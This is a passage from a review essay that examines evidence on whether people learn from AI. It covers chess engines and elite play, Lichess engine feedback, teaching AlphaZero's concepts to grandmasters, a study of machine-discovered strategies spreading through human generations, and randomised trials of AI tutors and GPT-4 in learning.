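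Players with access to computers did better than the others by 4.9 points in games where the opponent blundered and by 7.7 points in other games. "Did not learn" is too strong a conclusion to draw from that 2.8-point difference. The difference may also arise because a player who was going to win anyway has less to gain from an opponent's blunder.

### Elite players after engines overtook them

The best commercial chess programs drew level with the best humans between 2002 and 2006. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked for these programs' effect on the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. They used the engine Stockfish to grade 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. Their main measure is accuracy, which is 100% when a player always chooses the engine's move. They also counted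 exact matches with the engine, the average loss per move, and errors of three sizes, the largest being those that lost the equivalent of at least two pawns.

The top players' accuracy improved gradually from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s. Their average accuracy each year had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine available. This doesn't show that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate.

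The juniors improved abruptly around 1999, and the seniors in the mid-2010s. The seniors' jump may be an artefact, because the data contain few of their moves from the early years. When the juniors improved, home computers could already run strong chess programs, but the internet was also giving players databases of games and opponents from anywhere in the world. Young players were also starting serious careers earlier. The record age for the youngest grandmaster (the highest title in chess) stood at 15 years and 6 months from 1958 to 1991 and had fallen to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. Extra years of experience would make juniors more accurate whatever they trained with, though computers may be part of the reason they could start so young. The groups also contain different people each year, so a growing pool of serious players could raise the standard of the top 20 without anyone learning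 from a machine.

Engines based on neural networks, the technique behind AlphaGo, became available to chess players from 2018. Bilalić and colleagues found little sign that these engines improved elite play, and the seniors' improvement had begun before the engines arrived. The accuracy of the top players and the juniors fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because time limits were shorter or because players were competing from home during the pandemic. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero his "hero" and said that it had made him a very different player. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was a little below its peak in the early 2010s. Either the new style did not make him stronger or the accuracy measure does not capture what he learned.

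Bilalić and colleagues offer a good explanation for the contrast with Go. Neural networks took Go programs from far below the best professionals to far above them in about two years. In chess, they added less than 30 Elo points to engines that the best players already could not beat. Elite chess players had by then been learning from superhuman engines for about a decade.

The studies also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out each game's first ten moves because elite players know them from theory, whereas the Go researchers found most of the improvement in the opening. Go professionals hardly improved in the middle game either, so the two games may differ less than the main findings suggest.

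Ordinary tournament players may have gained more than the elite. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million slow games from 2015 to 2023. Draws rose from 24% of games before the pandemic to 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings barely changed. An improvement shared by everyone doesn't raise ratings, but it can raise the share of draws, because stronger players draw more often. Judged by draws, players rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like players rated 2144 before it, and those rated 1700 like those rated 1906. Draws rose about as much when the same two people met again with the same colours, so newcomers don't explain the change.

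Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that the cause was Stockfish 12, which added a neural network to the engine in September 2020. This seems doubtful, because they had no data on who used engines or which moves people played, and the release came during the pandemic. Players had already been able to study with superhuman engines for over a decade, and it is hard to see why a stronger one would suddenly be worth 200 points to a club player. Months of online chess during lockdowns are at least as plausible a cause. Players may also have become more willing to settle for a draw without playing any better.

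### Lichess users who ask for feedback

None of these researchers could see which players used a computer. That is possible on Lichess, a free chess website with more than 90 million games a month. After a game, a player can have Stockfish grade every move and show what would have been better. This feedback ought to teach, because the engine is superhuman and the player has already made her own attempt. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, used data from 52,251 players over more than five years to find out whether it did.

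The site shows that somebody requested an analysis of a game, but not who. The researchers therefore used games against bots (programs that play on the site at various strengths), where the human player almost certainly requested the analysis. They followed each player for up to 50 of these games and measured accuracy in much the same way as Bilalić and colleagues did.

Players choose whether to request computer analysis, so the records contain several selection effects, which are differences between users and non-users that existed before they used the AI. Players were about twice as likely to request analysis after a success (21%) as after a loss (11%), and stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to look at their losses. Comparing each player with her own earlier games removes fixed differences such as talent, but not changes in motivation. Someone who becomes keen on chess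 in March may analyse more games, solve more puzzles and play better in April, but the analysis may not have caused the improvement.

Before any correction for motivation, analysing games had no overall relation to later accuracy. Behind this average, each loss that a player had analysed went with accuracy 0.05 points higher on the 100-point scale, and each win with accuracy 0.05 points lower. The apparent gain is small. Ten analysed losses would add half a point, when accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. An earlier version of the paper concluded that feedback on failures improves later play. In the latest version, the gain disappears after a correction known as a control function, which works like this:

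1. Find something that affects whether a player requests analysis but has no other connection with how well she plays. Riedl and Bogert chose two things: whether she had discovered the feature yet, and how many games other people analysed that day, which should fall when the server has problems.
2. Use these to predict whether she will request analysis of each game.
3. Subtract the prediction from what she really did. The remainder contains everything that the prediction missed, including her motivation.
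4. Add this remainder to the equation for her accuracy. If keen players both request more analysis and play better, the remainder should absorb that link, and any effect still attached to feedback should come from the feedback itself.

Riedl and Bogert made a similar correction for losing, because unmotivated players may lose more games as well as analyse fewer of them. They predicted losses from the opponent's strength, the player's recent results and how often she had been playing. With both corrections, the estimated effect of feedback was zero for wins and for losses. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the feedback.

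This conclusion depends on the assumptions in the first step, which look doubtful. The method is supposed to separate out motivation, but it counts a player as having discovered the feature once she has used it, and she may well first use it because she is becoming more motivated. Discovery also multiplies the estimated odds of requesting analysis by more than a thousand trillion. Estimates that large usually mean that a variable almost restates the outcome, and a player who hasn't discovered the feature has, by definition, never requested analysis. Other people's use of the feature is a better variable because the player doesn't control it, but it only weakly predicts her own requests.

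The correction for losing has a worse problem. Its remainder is associated with accuracy 5.17 points lower, probably just because players are less accurate in games they lose than in other games, by about 5 points, as the paper's summary statistics imply. Riedl and Bogert instead interpret the result as a sign that some players use feedback badly. Adjusting for the remainder can hide real learning, because a player who becomes more accurate through feedback will also lose less often, and the adjustment removes part of her improvement. The equation also holds her current rating fixed, which has a similar effect.

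Even so, there was no large gain before the correction, so a faulty correction can't have removed one. A better reason not to dismiss engine feedback is that these players received little of it. On average, the 52,251 players contributed fewer than eight games each and requested analysis of about one. The main estimates come from 8,304 of them, with about 21 games each. The records don't include any analysis of their games against humans. The paper provides decent evidence that occasional use of the feature teaches little, but almost none about the effects of sustained study.

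### A wider gap and fewer openings

Riedl and Bogert also report that feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half. They acknowledge that these figures include the effects of motivation. If feedback has no effect of its own, it isn't widening the gap, and the more motivated players would have pulled ahead without it. Early chess computers had, if anything, the opposite effect. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7 points among Western players and by 15 among Soviet players, who had no computers. Those machines were useful mainly to weaker players, and learning from them took no effort beyond playing chess.

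Riedl and Bogert also measured variety across all of Lichess, by how evenly players spread their games each day across the standard chess openings. They compared the 15 days before each of 42 site updates between 2020 and 2023 with the 15 days after. The release notes for 24 of the updates mentioned analysis, and the other 18 served as a comparison. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the updates that involved analysis and rose by 0.19 after the others. It hardly changed after 100 randomly chosen dates. Individual players who had requested more feedback also became slightly more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently.

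The direction matches what happened in Go, where a few corner patterns became dominant, but the updates are weak evidence for it. They came about every three weeks, so the days after one update were often also the days before the next. Riedl and Bogert also don't show that the 24 updates led more people to use the analysis. People's openings changed even more within two weeks after unrelated updates, which suggests that the measure is quite noisy.

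### Why Go professionals improved when Lichess users did not

Motivation is the obvious difference between these groups, and Riedl and Bogert offer it as the explanation. A Go professional's living depends on finding her mistakes, while the typical Lichess user prefers to look at games that went well. But motivation can't be the whole explanation. The South Korean conscripts were also professionals, and they fell behind colleagues who had engines. Soviet players were hardly less serious about chess than Western ones. In both cases, circumstances outside the players' control largely decided who could train with a computer, and the players with access improved more. It seems, then, that committed players would not have learned as much without computers, although Lichess users can turn to free puzzles and drills instead.

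Depth of study probably matters more. Go professionals work with engines daily, whereas Lichess records a request for analysis the same way whether the player spends ten seconds or an hour on it, and Riedl and Bogert say they could not measure depth of study. Weaker players may also learn less from the same hour, and Barthelemy argues that engine evaluations need adapting for them. Who controls the help also makes a difference. In a randomised trial in chess clubs, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, students who could use an AI tutor whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64%.

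The choice of outcome measure also makes learning easier to detect in Go. Go researchers graded opening moves, which come up often and which players can prepare at home. Accuracy on Lichess covers the whole game, most of it spent in positions the player will never see again, so a user could learn a better fifth move from the engine and barely change her average.

The largest difference between the Go and chess studies may be what they compared. The Go studies compare a profession before and after engines arrived, so the gains include what players learned from colleagues and opponents who had studied with one. Riedl and Bogert estimated the effect of one more analysed game on one player on Lichess, where everybody already has the engine. Users who never request an analysis still meet engine-tested openings from their opponents, which makes the feature look less useful than engines have been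 to chess as a whole. Nobody has matched individual Go professionals' hours with an engine to their later results. Such a comparison might also show only a small benefit from one extra session.

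## Experiments that teach people strategies discovered by machines

Experiments can show what people learn from a machine more precisely than records of their games can, because researchers choose what to teach and then test people on problems they have never seen. Two recent experiments did this with strategies that machines had discovered on their own. One taught four of the world's best chess players, and the other recruited more than a thousand members of the public for an unfamiliar puzzle.

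### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games, so it may use ideas that people have never had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position and suggests moves, with a search that explores how play might continue. Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, which together score how strongly the idea is present. If AlphaZero prefers a line of play because it gives White more space, for example, then weights that measure space should give that line a higher score than the lines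 it rejected. The researchers looked for such weights in three steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's games for positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that matter in these positions are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero considered best and some lines that its search had found to be worse.
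3. They looked for weights v that satisfy v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers along the chosen and the rejected line. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. From all the weights that qualified, they picked the set with the smallest total size, which strips out whatever is irrelevant to the idea.

This produces many candidate ideas, most of them too specific or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same weights separated the chosen line from a worse one. They took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept an idea only if this training improved the weaker version's play more than training on random positions from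 AlphaZero's games did. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

To test whether each idea was new, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran positions from both sets of games through the network and tried to reconstruct the idea's weights from the patterns they found in each set. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 ideas passed both tests.

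A strategy can be new in this sense even if people already know the ideas behind it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, which puts White's bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, together worth 6, and still have the better position. Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but combining the two in this kind of position seems to be new, and the grandmaster called it "not natural".

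### Four grandmasters before and after

The four players rank in the top 0.004% worldwide and hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four ideas. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per idea. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, but without any explanation or name for the idea. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas, again without help. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the rounds before and after the teaching. The final round is a withdrawal test. Because the positions were new, it also measures transfer.

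| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to almost half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks like a mistake. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average can't have a standard error much below 0.3. At 0.3 the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less certain than at 0.12.

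The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen answers in which the obvious move was wrong, a grandmaster might stop trusting obvious moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong look for unobvious ideas anyway. That argument is less reassuring for the first grandmaster, who found none of the first 12 answers and then 5 of the next 12, and may have worked out what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

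The researchers did use a suitable control when they taught copies of AlphaZero, by training some of them on random positions. They could have done the same with people, or added puzzles to the final round that tested ideas the player had not studied. If players improved as much on those puzzles as on the others, that would point to a general change in approach. The players' general approach may well have changed to some extent, because the copies that learned a specific idea also got better at random positions.

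The study also had no delayed test, so nobody knows whether the grandmasters could still apply the ideas a month later or ever used them in a tournament. Schut and colleagues fairly call it a proof of concept. The results make it likely that elite players can take something useful from AlphaZero's moves and apply it to new positions soon afterwards. They don't show that these carefully selected puzzles teach more than the engine analysis such players already do.

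### Weaker players may need reasons

Grandmasters may be able to work out the reasons for AlphaZero's moves themselves, but weaker players often can't follow an engine's line. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) compared chess advice with and without reasons. Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help.

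Das and Chernova randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group practiced without help. The second group saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board. The third group also got a short reason for the move, which a program assembled from the factors in Stockfish's scoring. The fourth group got reasons that also drew on facts the researchers had added because the scoring left them out, such as an approaching checkmate.

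In the unaided games, neither people who had seen only highlighted moves nor those who had received reasons based on the engine's scoring did significantly better than people who had practised alone. The group given the fuller reasons won significantly more often than both the practice and highlighted-move groups. The groups were similar on the first day and diverged over the next two, so at least some of the learning probably lasted overnight.

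It isn't clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. The fourth group's results did not differ significantly from the third's, and it was the only group the program warned about checkmates. A beginner might improve just by learning to look for them. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from highlighted moves.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

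Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would keep passing on a machine's strategy after the machine was gone. They recruited 1,155 people online in Britain and the United States. Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 linked nodes, and each link they followed raised or lowered their score. They could see only the links leading from nodes they had already visited.

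A reasonable way to play was to find links worth 200 points and keep using them, for a maximum of 2,000. Links worth 400 also existed, but a player could reach them only by first taking at least three losses of 50. The best possible score was therefore

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

Most people never took those losses. One participant wrote that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

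The machine was a small program that learned by trial and error. In about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks, it found the 200-point strategy and then the better one. People in the first generation also had about five minutes, but completed only six networks. The program was superhuman at this task because it could practise much faster, and needed no special insight.

Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. The other 15 were entirely human and served as a control.

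From the second generation on, participants first tried two networks alone. They then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that this player might be a machine, but not whether it was. On each of four networks, they watched the player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they played four new networks unaided, and the next generation could learn from those games. Apart from the repeated tries during teaching, nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

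In the all-human populations, one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned it. The strategy lasted to the end in nine of these populations, through three more generations without machines, and died out in the other six. Most people (87%) chose to learn from the highest-scoring player, which helped the strategy survive.

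A strategy could "last" by this definition without being common. Brinkmann and colleagues counted it as present if the best player in a generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. Average scores give a better idea of how much everyone benefited:

| Generation | Populations that began with machines | All-human populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 |
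| Fifth | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

Four generations after the machines were gone, people in the populations that began with machines were still doing better than people in the all-human populations, though the size of the final difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). The gap had narrowed, and more than half of the narrowing came from improvement in the all-human populations. The averages also suggest that many people in the populations that began with machines didn't use the better strategy reliably.

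Before and after learning from another player, participants also wrote down how they approached the task, in notes that the next generation did not see. Three people who did not know which population a note came from judged whether it described accepting losses on purpose. In the later generations of the populations that began with machines, the share of notes describing this strategy rose from 2.7% before learning to 39.8% after. In the all-human populations, it went from 1.7% to 1.9%. One participant advised others to "Take a loss for the first three moves" and then go back and forth between two high-scoring points.

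This is good evidence that many people understood the strategy and weren't just imitating moves. But people can state a strategy without being able to use it. In the first generation of the all-human populations, 7 of 120 people wrote down a similar strategy, usually in vague terms, and did not score any better for it.

### Three conditions for a strategy to last

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy will change how people solve problems only if it is hard for people to discover, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. The researchers explored these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents, in which five machines could join the first generation.

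The simulated humans have ten tries each and use only 1% of their tries on the unobvious strategy. If each such try succeeds one time in 1,000, a simulated human has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the strategy, and an all-human population of 400 has about a 4% chance that anyone finds it. A machine that makes 100,000 tries and uses half of them on the unobvious strategy is practically certain to find it.

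If the strategy is easy to discover, people find it on their own and machines add little. If it is hard to pass on, machines find it but it dies out among humans. It also dies out if learners don't notice its advantage, either because luck affects the scores too much or because they pay too little attention to the scores. Recognising a good teacher matters less if machines are present in every generation, as they are for Go professionals who study with engines daily.

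These results follow fairly directly from the way the simulation works. An agent acquires a strategy from its teacher with a fixed probability, and an agent that knows both strategies always uses the better one. Unlike these agents, real people forget strategies, only partly understand them and return to old habits.

The pilot studies show how hard it was to find a task that met all three conditions. In the first, people could not repeat the better strategy even after seeing it. When the researchers added written instructions, still only 4 of 10 participants could carry out the strategy or describe it. A simpler version failed because some people discovered the strategy on their own. People also struggled in versions that required an exact number of large losses. The final task rewarded the simpler rule of taking a loss whenever one was offered.

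Brinkmann and colleagues also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which always taking the largest immediate reward beat that rule, because such exceptions had confused people in a pilot. The experiment shows that a machine's strategy can last among people, but because the researchers adjusted the task in these ways, it doesn't show how often real discoveries would meet the conditions. They say the range of suitable conditions may be fairly narrow.

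### From a one-sentence rule to years of practice

Max Planck Neuroscience's public summary, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (2026), says the study shows when AI can create "a lasting expansion of human knowledge". The knowledge lasted in populations, but nobody tested whether individual participants retained it. Participants typically finished in about 14 minutes and took their final test soon after learning the strategy. A strategy can survive in a population by passing quickly from person to person, even if each person forgets it within a week.

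The strategy can also be stated in one sentence, whereas chess takes ten years or 5,000 hours to master, according to estimates cited by Das and Chernova. Most of that time goes into learning when a rule applies. A beginner can learn in a minute that giving up a queen is sometimes worthwhile, but may need years to recognise when. Brinkmann's participants hardly needed such judgement, because the researchers had removed the networks in which the rule did worse. Their main obstacle was a reluctance to accept losses, and a few demonstrations were enough for many of them to overcome it.

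The result is therefore most relevant where experts share a mistaken habit that they can easily correct, as with the new corner patterns in Go. Judgement in the middle game, where Go players improved much less, is harder to pass on.

The puzzles that Schut and colleagues used require something closer to this kind of judgement, since no simple rule solves them. But their four players had already spent most of their lives on chess. The results suggest that a machine can add to existing expertise, and provide little evidence about whether a beginner could build such expertise by learning from one.

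## Randomised trials that give AI help and then remove it

A 12-week trial compared how much chess club members, from beginners to advanced players, learned from two versions of an AI tutor. Stefanos Poulidis, a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, designed the trial with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, and they reported it in 2025 in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. Unlike the researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, they randomly assigned players to two groups, so the groups should have differed only by chance at the start. They also tested the players again weeks after the training ended.

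### A button that reveals the best move

The 216 participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a summary by the oceanographer and teaching blogger Mirjam Glessmer (2026). They practised at home, alongside their usual coaching, and received $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

The researchers built an app for the trial and present it on the website *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Students played against an engine set to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted them that there was a best move to find but didn't name it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed, with an explanation. One group had only these alerts, while the other also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it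 and a likely continuation.

After 12 weeks, the students with alerts alone performed 64% better without help than they had at the start of the trial, and those with the button performed 30% better. Poulidis's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, doesn't specify the score behind these percentages, so they can't be converted into rating points or extra games won.

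The button had looked like an advantage during training, when students who had it played better and the others caught up only towards the end. The follow-up tests are the most valuable part of the trial. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference between the groups persisted weeks later, when any annoyance at losing the button should have worn off.

However, both groups received help from an engine, so the trial had no control group that used the app without tips. Poulidis and his colleagues found that both groups improved more than club members outside the study. But those members hadn't been assigned at random and didn't have the app, so they may have been less keen or practised less. The trial is good evidence that students learn less with an answer button than with alerts alone, but it doesn't show whether students with the button learned less than they would have by practising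 without AI.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. That would explain 15 of the 34 points between the groups, and the other 19 would come from what students did during the games. This rough calculation suggests that students with the button both practised less and learned less from each game.

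Poulidis reports that the harm came from requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. This is unsurprising, since a student has little to learn from a problem she would have solved anyway, or from one she couldn't have solved in an hour. But this finding is weaker than the main one because students chose when to ask for help. Those who asked for it with manageable positions may have been less committed in other ways too.

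### Asking for more help while knowing the cost

Students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the twelfth. By the end they were revealing the best move every three or four moves. They did this knowingly. One told the researchers, "Using the option won’t win me games against humans later on". Many also said that the button made training feel less rewarding. Asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of this group picked training with no tips at all, the most common choice.

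That answer fits Fudenberg and Levine's model of a researcher tempted to delegate her work. Someone who was merely impatient would want to keep the button, so wanting it removed suggests that resisting it takes effort. The survey is only suggestive, though, because the choice was hypothetical and "no tips" would also have removed the alerts.

Students may have formed a habit or lost confidence in their own moves, since temptation alone doesn't explain why requests doubled. The app may also have contributed, because it matched the engine to each student's level. If it estimated that level partly from games played with the button, it would have given these students increasingly strong opponents.

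More motivated students, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the trial, lost much less from having the button, but they still learned less than they would have with alerts alone. Greater skill did not reduce the loss, and advanced players relied too heavily on the button just as beginners did. Lichess users also choose whether to use an engine, but they request its analysis after the game, when it can no longer replace their own attempt.

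### School mathematics with GPT-4

Hamsa and Osbert Bastani had already run a trial that did include a practice control. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes how they gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to pupils at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

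The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third set of classes had a version with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the effects behind these estimated average marks:

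| Marks out of 100 | Books and notes only | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 giving hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. Because the average exam mark was low, the 17% drop was only 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The hint version raised practice marks by 127% and left exam marks almost unchanged. That estimate is precise enough that an exam benefit of much more than 2 marks is unlikely.

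Pupils with the hint version more than doubled their practice marks but learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the correct solutions may also have helped, because the hint version was given them along with an instruction to withhold them. Plain GPT-4 had no such solutions and often made mistakes. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

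Bastani and colleagues concluded that the pupils did badly in the exam mainly because they had used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and not thought the problems through. To check whether GPT-4 had taught them wrong methods, the researchers compared exam problems according to how often it had failed on the matching practice problem. Its errors greatly reduced practice marks but had much less effect on exam marks.

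That is probably right, but the evidence is weak. For practice problems that GPT-4 always solved, the estimated loss on the matching exam problem was 3.5 marks out of 100, or about two-thirds of the overall loss. The standard error was 2.7 marks, so the true figure could be zero. The chess trial is more convincing because an engine's advice to a club player is hardly ever wrong, and the button still reduced learning.

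Learners noticed the harm in one trial but not in the other. Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with hints wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. The chess students knew that the button was bad for them. They had 12 weeks to find out, and they could easily imagine facing an opponent without it. They may also have been answering an easier question, because it is simpler to see that copying moves is a bad way to learn than to guess one's score under conditions one has never experienced.

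### Giving up after the AI disappears

Learners who lose AI help may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online in the United States. Participants first worked through a series of problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

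The first two experiments used fractions, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The session took about 15 minutes. This table gives the results for the last three problems. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Effect size (d) | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
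|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is unreliable. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people (26%) from the control group and only 6 of 191 (3%) from the AI group. The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the control group.

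This could explain the entire difference. Removing 26% of the AI group would have meant dropping about 44 more people. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75% of them, slightly more than the control group did. It is unlikely that all 44 failed every problem, but the calculation shows that the 17-point gap is weak evidence.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and excluded people based on these. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The effect on solving shrank by more than half, to d = −0.20, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.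 This was the largest of the three experiments, and its estimate for fractions is the one to use.

The reading experiment also had a pretest, though only a single question, and found larger effects on both measures, but it ended with only 168 people. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing AI help, but mixed evidence that they give up more often. A flawed experiment and a small one found that they do, while the best of the three found no clear difference.

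### People who wanted answers and people who wanted hints

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27% said they had mainly used it for hints or explanations, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The hint users solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group, which solved 77% and skipped 7%.

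Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised and can't establish that asking for answers did the damage or that hints are safe. A person who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers and will also skip hard problems later. Liu and colleagues say that these findings are not necessarily causal. They point out that the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three one-step fraction problems were too easy to show much about who could solve three-step problems or would be willing to try.

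The results of the people who reported no AI use show that the groups did differ. These 37 people solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although both had practised without AI. Even with so few people, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The abler or more conscientious participants apparently left the AI alone. If ability or effort influenced who used the AI at all, it probably also influenced who asked it for hints. Programmers who learned a software library called Trio with AI also varied in how they used it, so differences in their results may also reflect ability or effort.

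A proper test would assign some people to receive answers and others hints. The Turkish trial comes closest, and the chess trial did something similar with alerts. The results of both support giving help that leaves the learner to find the answer. These trials make it reasonable to believe that hints are less harmful. Liu's comparison does not, because participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

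### Less able, or less willing to try?

Participants in the fraction experiments earned a flat fee of about $3 and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers. A commenter on Glessmer's post about the chess trial objects that such people have good reason to finish quickly. Someone who hasn't had to think for a dozen problems, and then suddenly loses the tool the researchers encouraged her to use, may see no reason to start thinking. On this view, the experiments measured temporary irritation among paid online participants.

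The flat fee can't explain the difference by itself, because the control group was paid the same fee. The sudden removal of the assistant is a bigger problem. The sidebar in the second experiment was meant to address it, but losing three worked solutions that participants have already read is very different from losing an assistant that does all the work.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. This is doubtful, since people are more likely to skip a problem they can't solve. The AI group also made more errors, as well as skipping more. In the first experiment, 23% of its answers to the final problems were wrong, compared with 15% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 19% and 16%. The extra errors could reflect a lack of practice or carelessness.

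Skill loss is an unlikely explanation, because adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. Most of them probably last did it at school. The control group could refresh their memory on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group copied the answers and missed that practice. Some of the AI group may also have lost the will to continue.

In the Turkish trial, exams counted towards pupils' final grades, and pupils who had practised with plain GPT-4 still did worse by about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the second fraction experiment. Harm of this size can therefore occur even when people have a reason to do well on the test. The causes may have differed, though, since the pupils were reviewing recent schoolwork and the adults in the fraction experiment were doing arithmetic for strangers.

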